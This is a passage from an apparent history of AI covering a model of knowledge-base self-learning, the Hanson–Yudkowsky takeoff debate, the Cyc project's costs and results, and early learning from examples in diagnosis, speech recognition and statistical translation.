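K is the number of items in the knowledge base, h is the number people add each year, and r is the number the system learns each year for every item it already has. The crossover point comes when the system learns as many items each year as people add, which happens when rK = h, or K = h/r.

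If people add 100,000 items a year and r is 1 per cent, the crossover is at 10 million items. Starting from an empty knowledge base, the equation gives

K = (h/r)(e^(rt) − 1)

after t years. K reaches h/r when e^(rt) = 2, so the time needed is 0.693/r, or about 69 years. By then people have typed in 6.9 million items and the system has learned the other 3.1 million.

| Items added by people each year (h) | Self-learning rate per year (r) | Crossover point | Years to reach it |
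|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 10 million | 69 |
| 200,000 | 1% | 20 million | 69 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 5 million | 35 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1 million | 7 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 million | 693 |

Doubling the staff does not change the crossover date, because the system has to learn twice as fast to match them. But the knowledge base reaches any given size sooner. With 200,000 new items a year, it reaches 10 million after about 41 years instead of 69. Hiring therefore helps if the goal is a fixed amount of knowledge, as Lenat and Feigenbaum believed.

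The Catch 22 implies that r depends on K. Suppose the system learns nothing for itself until it has a million items, after which r is 10 per cent. People take ten years to supply the first million. The system then starts learning for itself, at first adding 100,000 items a year, as many as people do. Ten years later it has about 4.4 million items, compared with 2 million from hand-coding alone. An observer in the ninth year would have seen no sign of this change, so we cannot tell from slow early progress whether a threshold exists.

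If r is constant and above zero, however small, growth eventually becomes exponential. To rule out acceleration, the sceptic has to show that r is zero or shrinks as knowledge accumulates.

The equation assumes that an old item goes on yielding new ones every year, but AM provides some evidence against this, because it got less and less out of its original heuristics. If each item is soon exhausted, the system may be subcritical in Turing's sense, and growth then settles back to a steady rate. In an intermediate case, where self-learning is proportional to the square root of the amount of knowledge, K, knowledge eventually grows roughly as the square of time, which is faster than a steady rate but much slower than exponential growth.

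Ability may not accelerate as much as K does, because some items are more useful than others. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves thought that each new piece of knowledge about a task is more valuable than the last until the system reaches competence, and that later pieces mostly help with rare cases. So a system could double its knowledge without getting much better at a task it already did well.

### Content or architecture

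The argument returned in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, debated online. They disagreed about how likely a sudden local takeoff was, in which one project's AI would improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky had suggested that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He thought the program lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

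Hanson replied that Lenat had instead concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated architecture, the design of a system's learning and reasoning. If so, Hanson argued, a sudden takeoff driven by better architecture was less plausible. A team with a brilliant design would still need time to acquire knowledge, and its rivals might acquire the same knowledge. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed.

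Yudkowsky answered by pointing to his earlier essays, including "Artificial Addition". It describes a world in which nobody understands how addition works, so engineers build calculators by typing in sums one at a time. They always need more sums, and some hope the machine will learn the rest by reading. Their real problem is that they do not know the procedure for addition. A table of all the sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, while the method taught in schools needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying.

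The analogy works well for knowledge that a short procedure can generate, such as sums. It works less well for facts such as the capital of Peru, which no general principle will produce. Hanson doubted that Lenat would have denied the value of general principles. The open question was how much of the knowledge an intelligent system needs can be generated from such principles, rather than acquired as individual facts.

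Yudkowsky also doubted that Cyc's entries amounted to knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in such a program with a meaningless label and seeing what the program could still do. Hanson expected programs to be able to use Cyc's structured entries well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models later learned from ordinary text without Cyc. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without studying human games.

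In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a machine that learned to read with understanding could quickly absorb what people had already written, and so become much more capable even if its architecture was hard to improve. This weakens Hanson's argument, because a need for content slows a takeoff only if the content is slow to acquire. Nor would human typing speed limit the machine, as the sceptic argued, because people have already spent centuries writing the books and the machine could take them all in as fast as it could read. After that, it would have to wait for people to write more or make its own discoveries, the stage that Lenat and Feigenbaum had put last.

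## Cyc: the attempt to write in enough knowledge for a machine to start learning

Lenat's Cyc project directly tested the argument that a program with enough hand-coded knowledge could go on to learn for itself. Work began in September 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved in the mid-1990s to a new company, Cycorp.

The team mainly wanted commonsense knowledge, the things nearly everyone knows and seldom states. Lenat (1995) gave as examples that a person has to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks leave such things out, so the team started from encyclopedia articles and wrote down both what each sentence stated and what its author had assumed readers already knew.

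Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd planned in *CYC* (1985) to begin with about 400 articles, each of a different kind, from a one-volume desk encyclopedia. They expected these to reveal most of the common sense that the other articles relied on. A larger and less expert staff would then add the remaining 30,000 or so articles, at about one paragraph per person per day. The total came to roughly 150 person-years.

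### Writing in a fact

Cyc first stored its knowledge in frames, with slots like those of AM's concepts. The first article the team encoded was about coke, the fuel left when coal is heated without air. The frame for coke had slots for colour (grey), hardness (high), porosity (high), ingredients and uses. The team had trouble answering questions from this frame because coke is hard compared with coal but soft compared with diamond. They replaced the hardness slot with one that compared coke with other solid fuels.

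The team also moved each fact up to the most general frame for which it was true. An account of irrigation, for example, was mostly about transporting things. Once the team had moved it to a frame for transport, they could add rain quickly, since rain also carries water from one place to another. Finally, the team added the knowledge that articles left unstated. The coke article mentioned that coke helps to extract metal from ore, but left readers to infer that the metal must be worth more than the coke and the ore.

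Even a short sentence could take some working out. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings in "Grebes have small wings". It could describe:

- the actual length of a grebe's wings
- the length to expect, given that grebes are aquatic birds
- the length to expect, given the size of a grebe's other parts
- the length of the wings relative to those of most aquatic birds
- the length of the wings relative to the grebe's other parts
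- the fifth measure for grebes, divided by the same measure for typical aquatic birds.

The last of these is the meaning in the encyclopedia. Suppose, with invented figures, that a grebe's wings are 1.2 times the average length of its body parts, while a typical aquatic bird's are twice the average. Dividing 1.2 by 2 gives 0.6, so the grebe's wings are small. A bird with typical proportions but half the usual size would score 0.5 on the fourth measure, which also makes its wings small, but 1 on the sixth, which makes them normal. The team created a separate slot for each meaning. Human readers pick the right meaning without noticing the others, but the person typing in the knowledge had to choose one deliberately.

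To save work, staff usually copied a similar frame and edited it. For example, they could make a frame for patients by copying the one for students, which already recorded that students are people who receive a service. They then only had to add that the service is medical care and that a typical patient has a health problem.

The 1985 paper also shows how this might make an expert system less brittle. A medical program might contain the rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, the patient has it. In Cyc, asking was a kind of communicating, and the frames for communicating and remembering listed what each required. By negating those requirements, Cyc could work out exceptions the expert had not entered, such as a patient who misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer, or did not want to tell the truth.

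### From frames to logic

Frames could not easily express statements such as "Ann hopes that Bob believes the shop is shut", so by the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a logical language that allows statements about other statements. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how Cyc reasons with CycL. Lenat wrote it with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shortly before his own death.

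In their example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc has to work out whether the person is smiling. Cyc needs rules stating that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this assumption with the rules, two statements at a time. For example, the first two rules imply that people love their daughters. After several more steps, the program reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption and concludes that the person is smiling.

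Each of these rules has exceptions, so the conclusion is only probable. The risk of error grows with the length of the argument, and Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long. If each step had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, all hundred would be right only 37 per cent of the time. Cyc therefore also searched for arguments against a conclusion.

Cycorp grouped assertions into contexts, which it called microtheories. For example, the assertion that standing up and cheering is a good way to show approval belongs in a context for football matches but not in one for lectures. When a new assertion contradicted an old one, a software tool alerted the person entering it. That person could often resolve the conflict by assigning the two assertions to different contexts, such as different years.

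Speed was a harder problem, because a general procedure for proving statements in CycL was far too slow. The team therefore wrote specialised reasoning modules. One stored, for each place, all the places inside it, so that Cyc could look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following a chain of dozens of links. Cyc had 20 such modules by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The team eventually switched off the general procedure after noticing that over a million queries in a row had reached it and run out of time.

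Lenat and Feigenbaum argued in 1987 that intelligent behaviour needed no sophisticated new control structure, because methods of reasoning were just more knowledge. But people had to supply that knowledge too. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, staff showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how the experts avoided such a laborious route, and wrote a new module from the answers. This extended the old interviews between knowledge engineers and experts to cover how experts reasoned as well as what they knew.

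### Forecasts and results

Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, reported that Cyc had about half a million entries. He expected that number to grow tenfold by mid-1990 and tenfold again by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he expected Cyc to reach the crossover, where it would learn mostly by itself and from online texts. He gave "September 1, 1994" as a tongue-in-cheek answer to the title's question.

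| | Size of knowledge base | Labour | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 estimate | Under 1 million frames | About 200 person-years | $50 million | About a decade |
| 1989 forecast | About 50 million entries | Not given | Not given | Crossover around the end of 1994 |
| 1995 count | About 1 million handwritten axioms | About 100 person-years | Not given | No crossover yet |
| Eventual total | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years | $200 million | No crossover after four decades |

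The 1995 figures come from a progress report also called *CYC*, and the eventual totals come from Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history published in 2025. The rows count different things, since a frame holds several facts and an axiom in CycL can express more than a slot can.

At $200 million for 30 million assertions, Cyc cost about $6.70 per assertion. The 1987 estimate was $50 per frame. The frame for coke had seven slots of real content, and seven assertions at $6.70 cost about $47, so each fact cost about as much as planned, ignoring inflation. At roughly seven facts per frame, the planned million frames would have held about seven million facts. Cycorp therefore spent four times the planned budget and got about four times the planned knowledge, but Cyc still did not begin learning on its own.

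The totals also suggest that entering knowledge became only somewhat easier as Cyc grew. Lenat had reported in 1989 that each new fact was taking less and less work. People still entered the knowledge, but what Cyc already contained helped them generalise new entries and find conflicts, creating a modest self-improvement loop. Up to 1995 the project produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year. From then until Liu's count it added some 29 million in 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. Output per person thus rose by about half over nearly three decades, far too little for a takeoff. Much of that gain may have come after 2015, when Cycorp concentrated on commercial customers, whose written business rules are easier to formalise than common sense.

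Cycorp also couldn't speed things up much by hiring. According to Lenat and Marcus, larger teams generally produced less in total, because their work was less coherent and more people had to report to one another. The sceptical argument allowed for extra staff to speed up growth, but Cyc could use only a limited number.

### Customers, but no public test

Cycorp found paying uses for Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a type of heart operation), and the system was meant to return suitable patients with its reasons for choosing them. Lucid, a company set up to sell Cyc's technology, was also working with banks. Cycorp had earlier built a database of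 terrorist groups and attacks for the American government.

Such projects do not clearly show how much Cyc's common-sense knowledge contributed. Staff added specialist knowledge for each customer, and a conventional expert system or database might have done some of the same work. A fair test would have run the same application with and without the general knowledge, but Cycorp published no such comparison. It also published no systematic evaluation of what the knowledge base covered, and the organisations that evaluated Cyc privately did not publish their results. Cycorp released a small part of the system, OpenCyc, for anyone to use, then withdrew it in 2017.

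*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests that its closed design may be one reason. Marcus, who admired the project, thought its biggest problem from an academic point of view was that it was proprietary. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and still shows no evidence of general intelligence, and thinks secrecy and insularity made matters worse. Secrecy can explain why other researchers neither built on Cyc nor found its faults, but it explains less well why Cyc did not start learning inside Cycorp, where staff could see everything.

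### Why Cyc did not start learning

Cyc may still have known too little. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 20 to 50 per cent of a million concepts would probably be enough, but two years later Lenat wrote of tens of millions of facts. Anyone can defend a threshold that moves like this by saying that the next ten million entries will be enough. Cyc therefore refuted the forecasts but did not rule out a higher threshold.

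Lenat and Marcus estimated that Cyc could draw tens of billions of new conclusions from its tens of millions of assertions in a single step, or about a thousand for each assertion. That looks far above the critical level in Turing's comparison with an atomic pile. But most of these conclusions were of little use. For example, Cyc could work out how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, because people had already told it how many thumbs people have. A machine can deduce an almost unlimited number of new statements in this way and still depend on people for anything it can't deduce.

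Cyc was supposed to learn new facts by reading, but to do so it had to translate English into CycL, which already requires common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", it refers to the barn. A program has to know that horses have heads and barns have roofs to read either sentence correctly. The team could turn CycL into passable English fairly easily with templates, but translating English into CycL remained difficult. In 2023, after four decades, people still checked every axiom by hand before adding it. Cyc never properly reached the second stage of Lenat's programme, so its record doesn't show whether learning would speed up in a machine that reads well.

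Other critics thought more entries would not have helped because the representation was wrong. In a 1991 reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum, *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith objected that they jumped from broad principles to engineering without a theory to connect the two, including an account of how symbols get their meaning. Smith thought meaning depends partly on how and where a system uses its symbols, which a list of context-free facts leaves out. Cyc's microtheories partly addressed this by recording the context in which an assertion holds, but people still had to describe each context in more symbols. Lenat and Marcus also doubted that even English could fully convey what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

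Marcus called Cyc neither a success nor a failure. He thought AI still had to solve the problem Lenat had chosen, getting machines to represent and reason about common sense, but would need a different approach. In their joint paper, he and Lenat proposed combining Cyc with language models, which they considered fluent but unreliable. ChatGPT had given them contradictory answers, first that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. They suggested using each system to check the other, treating a language model's claim as suspect if no logical argument supported it and a deduction by Cyc as suspect if hardly anything like it appeared in human writing.

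Their evidence came from the chatbots of 2023, and language models have since become much better at multi-step reasoning. Combining Cyc with a language model might have helped Cyc more than the language model, because the language model could translate English into CycL, and the difficulty of that translation had kept Cyc from reading. But the language model would have learned to read from ordinary text, without first being given Cyc's 30 million assertions.

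## Learning from examples before deep learning: rules, speech and translation

While Cyc's staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, other researchers challenged the sceptic's second premise, that knowledge enters a program only when a person encodes it. They wrote programs that learned rules or probabilities from examples, first for the narrow tasks that expert systems already handled, then for speech and translation, where years of writing rules had produced modest results.

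### Rules from known molecules

META-DENDRAL, the companion program to DENDRAL, looked for rules about which bonds break in a mass spectrometer, using molecules of known structure and their mass spectra. One part of the program listed the ways each molecule could break and matched them to the peaks in its spectrum. Another part began with the rule that any bond may break and added conditions about the neighbouring atoms as long as the evidence improved. A final part merged overlapping rules and dropped those that predicted peaks the spectra did not contain.

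Buchanan and colleagues (1976), in *Automatic Rule Formation in Mass Spectrometry by Means of the Meta-DENDRAL Program*, reported that Meta-DENDRAL recovered known rules for amines and oestrogens and produced the first published rules for three families of steroids. The steroid rules were new to chemists, so no expert could have dictated them.

Chemists had still built a good deal of their own knowledge into META-DENDRAL. They chose the vocabulary for describing an atom's surroundings, such as the element and the number of neighbours. They also ruled out bond breaks they thought implausible, such as those in double bonds. This kept the search manageable, but it meant that META-DENDRAL could not discover such a break if one did occur.

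### Choosing which question to ask

The Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan wrote ID3, a program that could learn in any field where the task was to sort cases into classes. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) estimated that interviews with experts typically yielded a few rules per person per day. That is faster than PUFF's engineers managed, but a complex system might need thousands of rules.

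ID3 builds a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, each described by its outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. Nine are labelled suitable for some activity and five unsuitable. ID3 has to choose which of the four attributes to test first.

It picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the answer. For a group with p suitable and n unsuitable mornings, the uncertainty in bits is

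I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n)).

This is 1 bit when the group is evenly divided and 0 when all its members belong to one class. For all 14 mornings, I(9, 5) is 0.940. Asking about the outlook splits them into three groups:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

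The average uncertainty after the question, weighted by the size of each group, is

(5/14) × 0.971 + (4/14) × 0 + (5/14) × 0.971 = 0.694.

The information gain for outlook is the drop from 0.940 to 0.694, or 0.246 bits. The gain is 0.151 bits for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so ID3 splits on outlook first. It then repeats the calculation within each group that is still mixed. Humidity perfectly separates the suitable sunny mornings from the unsuitable ones, and wind does the same for the rainy mornings. The tree does not use temperature. A person can read it as a few rules, such as "if it is sunny and the humidity is high, the morning is unsuitable".

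The procedure required little computation. Quinlan found correct trees for up to 30,000 cases with as many as 50 attributes. In a chess endgame with 715 distinct cases, ID3 trained on a fifth of them and correctly classified over 84 per cent of the rest, which a table of the training cases could not have classified at all.

Information gain can mislead, though. If each of the 14 mornings had a serial number, splitting on it would put every morning in its own group. The gain would be the full 0.940 bits, but the tree would be useless for classifying a new morning. Quinlan reports a milder case from medicine, where the program selected the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, over attributes that specialists thought more relevant. Errors in the data also reduced accuracy. When he randomised 5 per cent of the values of every attribute in one chess task, 12 per cent of the classifications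 were wrong.

### The soybean experiment

Michalski and Chilausky (1980), in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*, compared rules induced from examples with experts' rules. The task was to diagnose 15 soybean diseases from 35 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall and the colour of any spots on the leaves. They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' explanations of how they made a diagnosis. An induction program produced the other set from 290 cases that pathologists had diagnosed. They then tested both sets on 340 further cases.

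The group built the two sets of rules into an advisory system for farmers. The system, described in Michalski, Davis and colleagues' *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, scored how well each disease's rule matched the plant. The experts' rule for powdery mildew, for instance, put 80 per cent of the weight on three main signs: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and their upper surface has mildew. The other 20 per cent depended on low rainfall and a normal or higher temperature. If a plant had all three main signs and the temperature was normal, but rainfall was normal rather than low, the score was 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The system gave the highest-scoring disease as its first choice and listed any other disease scoring within 0.2 of it as an alternative.

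| | Rules from experts | Rules from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those listed | 96.9% | 100% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.9 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules nearly always listed the right disease but often did not rank it first. Pathologists could evidently say which signs matter for each disease, but had more trouble saying how to weigh those signs against each other. An induction program gets that information from the cases. Because the figures measure agreement with the pathologists' own diagnoses, they show that the program reproduced those diagnoses better than the experts' rules did, not that it diagnosed plants better than the pathologists themselves.

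An earlier trial by the same group had supported the same conclusion. According to Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, the induced rules misdiagnosed just one of 376 new plants, while rules taken from the pathologist Barry Jacobsen were 83 per cent accurate. Jacobsen worked hard on his rules and raised their accuracy to 93 per cent, closing over half the gap. He then adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material.

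Clerical errors may explain some of the rest. A version of Michalski and Chilausky's cases, known as the *Large Soybean Database*, has been in a public archive since Tan and Schlimmer donated it in 1988. Another learning program scored 97.1 per cent on it. Marion Edwards checked the published rules against the archived cases, and Bloedorn (1992) reported her findings in *Soybean data explanation*. The experts' rule for one root rot required less rain than normal, but all ten archived cases of the disease had more than normal. She could not reproduce the published results even for simple rules, though the archived data were not identical to the original set.

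The data had faults too. In 144 archived cases the stem was normal but the plant had fallen over, and Edwards concluded that someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. The experts' rule for a leaf spot disease required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. The archived cases fitted the induced rule, but a second set of cases from Michalski fitted the experts' rule. An induction program cannot detect such a mistake because it learns whatever the cases contain.

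### Who supplies the answers and the attributes

Donald Michie, who ran an AI laboratory in Edinburgh, thought that induction avoided the bottleneck altogether. His group's tests had convinced him that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. But experts also train apprentices, mostly by showing them well-chosen cases, and he proposed teaching machines the same way. The expert would supply examples, look at the rules the machine induced, and add more examples wherever the rules seemed wrong. Bloomfield was more cautious. In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, he examined Expert-Ease, a commercial program descended from ID3, and proposed criteria for choosing fields that suited it.

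The examples need answers attached, but Michie pointed out that these need not come from an expert. In some chess endgames, a computer can work backwards from every finished position to calculate who wins, even in positions where masters struggle. Answers can also come from observed outcomes. One of Michie's students trained a program to forecast the Dow Jones share index, once on a professional forecaster's predictions and once on what the index did next. Training on the index avoids copying the forecaster's mistakes, so the program could in principle do better than he does.

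*Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* (Langley and Simon, 1995) describes a case of this kind at American Express in Britain. Loan officers decided on the 10 to 15 per cent of applicants whom a statistical formula could neither accept nor reject, but they were right about who would default no more than half the time. Michie and his colleagues induced a decision tree from 1,014 past cases in less than a week, and it was right 70 per cent of the time. Interviewing the loan officers could hardly have produced that result, since they did not have the knowledge themselves.

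This undermined the sceptic's second premise. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich asked what a program could do with unlimited computing time. If learning only speeds the program up, the answer stays the same, and he did not count that as acquiring knowledge. By this test, Cyc's deductions about Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother were not new knowledge, but a decision tree for loans was, because no amount of computing could have shown which applicants default until the program had the records.

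Michie knew of no source for the attributes except the specialist, although he found that experts had little trouble naming what to measure and that the program ignored any measurement it did not need. Omissions were a harder problem, because ID3 and its relatives could choose among the attributes people gave them but could not create new ones. Langley and Simon describe a survey of the night sky in which astronomers labelled objects as stars, galaxies and so on, and a program induced a decision tree from standard measurements such as brightness and area. The first results were poor. The researchers and astronomers then devised additional attributes, and accuracy rose to 94 per cent, which was good enough for scientific use.

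Induction also made maintenance easier but did not eliminate it. Westinghouse used induced rules to control the production of nuclear fuel pellets, and its engineer reran the induction program whenever new data arrived. At a Slovenian steelworks, an induced decision tree for monitoring a lubricant stopped working well after the factory changed supplier. Someone had to collect new cases, but that is still less work than revising the rules by hand, as XCON's staff did.

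### Speech recognition with written rules

Speech was a much harder test, because nobody could list a few dozen attributes that distinguish one sentence from another. The same word sounds different from one speaker to the next, and people run their words together. Between 1971 and 1976, the US military research agency ARPA paid several teams to build systems that could understand connected speech. The systems were supposed to handle a vocabulary of a thousand words and misunderstand fewer than one sentence in ten.

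Most of the teams treated this as a problem of combining expert knowledge. Hearsay-II, at Carnegie Mellon University, had separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and grammar. Each module posted its guesses to a shared store called a blackboard, where the others could build on or contradict them. *Review of the ARPA Speech Understanding Project* (Klatt, 1977) compared the results. Only Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, clearly met the target, understanding 95 per cent of sentences with a 1,011-word vocabulary. BBN's system understood 44 per cent and System Development Corporation's 24 per cent, though the tasks differed in difficulty.

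Harpy also contained hand-written knowledge, but its builders compiled it into a single network of some 15,000 states, which combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how neighbouring words blend. To recognise a sentence, the program looked for the path through the network that best fitted the sound. This approach came from Dragon, a system that James Baker had built at Carnegie Mellon for his doctorate. Baker had gone further and represented speech entirely in terms of probabilities. A group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, was independently developing the same approach.

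### Hidden Markov models

Both Baker and Jelinek's group used hidden Markov models, which represent a word as a series of states, with one or more for each sound. In each state, the model produces a short slice of sound according to certain probabilities, then either stays in that state or moves on. The states are called hidden because the recogniser receives only the slices of sound.

The words "say" and "ace" contain the same two sounds in opposite orders. In this example, the recogniser labels each slice of a recording as a hiss or a tone. The state for "s" produces a hiss with probability 0.8 and a tone with probability 0.2, while the state for the vowel produces a hiss with probability 0.1 and a tone with probability 0.9. After each slice, the model stays in its state with probability 0.6 and moves on with probability 0.4. The recording is two hisses followed by a tone.

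If the word was "say", the model may have spent two slices in "s" and one in the vowel. The probability of that is

(0.8 × 0.6) × (0.8 × 0.4) × (0.9 × 0.4) = 0.0553.

It may also have spent one slice in "s" and two in the vowel, which has a probability of 0.0069. The total for "say" is 0.0622. The same calculation for "ace" gives 0.0017, so "say" is 36 times more likely to have produced this recording. The model works for both fast and slow speakers because it adds up all the ways of dividing the slices between the sounds. Real systems took around a hundred slices a second and measured many properties of each.

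The program estimates the probabilities from recordings of people reading known sentences, starting with rough guesses. For each recording, it calculates how likely each possible division into sounds is under the current probabilities, and uses the results to give each state a fractional share of the slices. It then recalculates the probabilities from these shares and repeats the process. People supply only the recordings and transcripts, without marking where one sound ends and the next begins. This is far less work than describing the acoustics of each sound.

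### Adding a model of the language

A recogniser should choose the word string W that is most probable given the acoustic evidence A. By Bayes' rule,

P(W|A) = P(A|W) P(W) / P(A).

P(A) is the same for every candidate, because the recording does not change, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the W that maximises

P(A|W) P(W).

P(A|W) comes from the hidden Markov models and measures how well the words fit the sound. P(W), the language model, measures how likely anyone is to say those words. "The mail was late" and "the male was late" sound identical, so the acoustic models score them equally and the recogniser picks whichever has the higher P(W). P(W) can also outweigh the acoustic score. A sentence that fits the sound three times better than its rival still loses if it is a hundred times less probable as English.

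IBM estimated P(W) by counting triples of words in text. The probability of "late" after "mail was" is the number of times "mail was late" occurs divided by the number of times "mail was" occurs. Multiplying such fractions gives the probability of a whole sentence. Like self-supervised learning today, the method needed a great deal of text but no labels. Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer (1983), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition*, counted triples in 1.5 million words of patents on lasers. Of the triples in a further 300,000 words, 23 per cent had never occurred in the first set. A simple count would have given them a probability of zero, so the group blended in the frequencies of pairs and single words.

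By the mid-1980s IBM's Tangora system could take dictation with a vocabulary of 20,000 words if speakers paused after each one. Sphinx, which Kai-Fu Lee built at Carnegie Mellon, needed no pauses and no training on the user's voice. *An Overview of the SPHINX Speech Recognition System* (Lee, Hon and Reddy, 1990) reports tests on questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of 997 words. When Sphinx allowed any word to follow any other, it got 29 per cent of the words wrong. The error rate fell to 6 per cent when it had a list of allowed word pairs, and to 4 per cent when it also had the probability of each pair.

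These are errors per word, and Klatt's figures are for sentences understood, so the two programmes cannot be compared exactly. The questions spoken to Sphinx also followed a limited set of patterns, which made the next word easy to predict. But Sphinx worked for speakers it had never been trained on, and a larger collection of recordings could improve it without anyone writing a new rule.

### Translation without a dictionary

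Several members of Jelinek's group then applied the same formula to translation. They treated a French sentence F as an English sentence E that a noisy process had garbled into French. To translate F, the program searches for the E that maximises P(F|E) P(E). P(E) is a language model like the one for speech. Estimating P(F|E) requires texts that exist in both languages, so the group used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French.

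The difficulty is that such texts show which sentences correspond but not which words do. Brown and colleagues (1993), in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, solved this with five models of increasing complexity. The simplest, IBM Model 1, ignores word order. It can be worked by hand on three pairs of phrases in German and English:

- das Haus / the house
- das Buch / the book
- ein Buch / a book

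The program starts with no information about which words match, so it gives each of the four English words a probability of 0.25 as the translation of each German word.

It then goes through the pairs. In "das Haus / the house", the word "the" could be a translation of either "das" or "Haus". Both are equally probable at this stage, so the program credits each with half an occurrence of "the". It divides "house" between them in the same way. The second pair gives "das" another half of "the" and half of "book". "Das" now has credit for one "the", half a "house" and half a "book", a total of two words. Dividing each amount by two gives new probabilities of 0.5 for "the" and 0.25 each for "house" and "book". "The" is now the most probable translation because it is the only English word that appears both times "das" does.

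In the next round the program divides the credit according to these new probabilities. In the second pair, "the" now has a probability of 0.5 as a translation of "das" but only 0.25 as a translation of "Buch", so "das" gets two thirds of it. Repeating the whole calculation gives:

| Translation of "das" | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
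| house | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| book | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| a | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability that "das" translates as "the" keeps rising towards 1. As it rises, the program attributes less of "house" to "das" and more to "Haus". Although "Haus" occurs only once, beside "das", the program can still work out its meaning by elimination. IBM's formula uses the reverse probabilities, of the foreign word given the English one, but in this example the numbers are the same.

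Unlike Model 1, the later models account for the positions of words and for the fact that one English word may correspond to several French words, as "not" does to "ne … pas". The group trained them on 1.8 million pairs of sentences, with about 42,000 different English words and 58,000 French ones. The models learned the probabilities for the 2.4 billion possible word pairs from this data, without anyone entering them by hand.

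### Candide against Systran

In a small first trial, described in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown and colleagues (1990) restricted their program to the thousand most common English words and had it translate 73 French sentences from the parliamentary record. They judged 48 per cent of the translations acceptable. Over a third of the 73 were not grammatical English.

The group developed this into a full system, Candide, and DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, tested it in 1992 and 1993 against Systran. Systran was a commercial system, and its developers had been adding to its dictionaries and rules since the 1960s. Judges scored the output for fluency, meaning how well it read as English, and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original content it preserved. Berger and colleagues (1994) gave the scores in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, on a scale from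 0 to 1:

| | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |

Candide's translations were in better English, but Systran's kept more of the meaning. Both results make sense. Candide's language model had learned from a large amount of real English, which steered it towards natural sentences. Systran's dictionaries covered words that were rare or missing in the Canadian parliamentary debates Candide learned from, and the tests used other kinds of text.

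After a few years of work, a small group had built Candide to roughly match, but not surpass, Systran, the product of a quarter of a century of hand-coding. Candide was also improving faster, with its adequacy score rising by 0.095 in a year compared with 0.057 for Systran.

### Gains from more text

A system that learns from examples should improve when given more of them. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested this on the small problem of choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". Edited text contains the right answer, so they could make as many labelled examples as they liked by blanking out the word. Researchers had mostly used a million words or fewer for such problems, but Banko and Brill trained four learning methods on up to a billion words.

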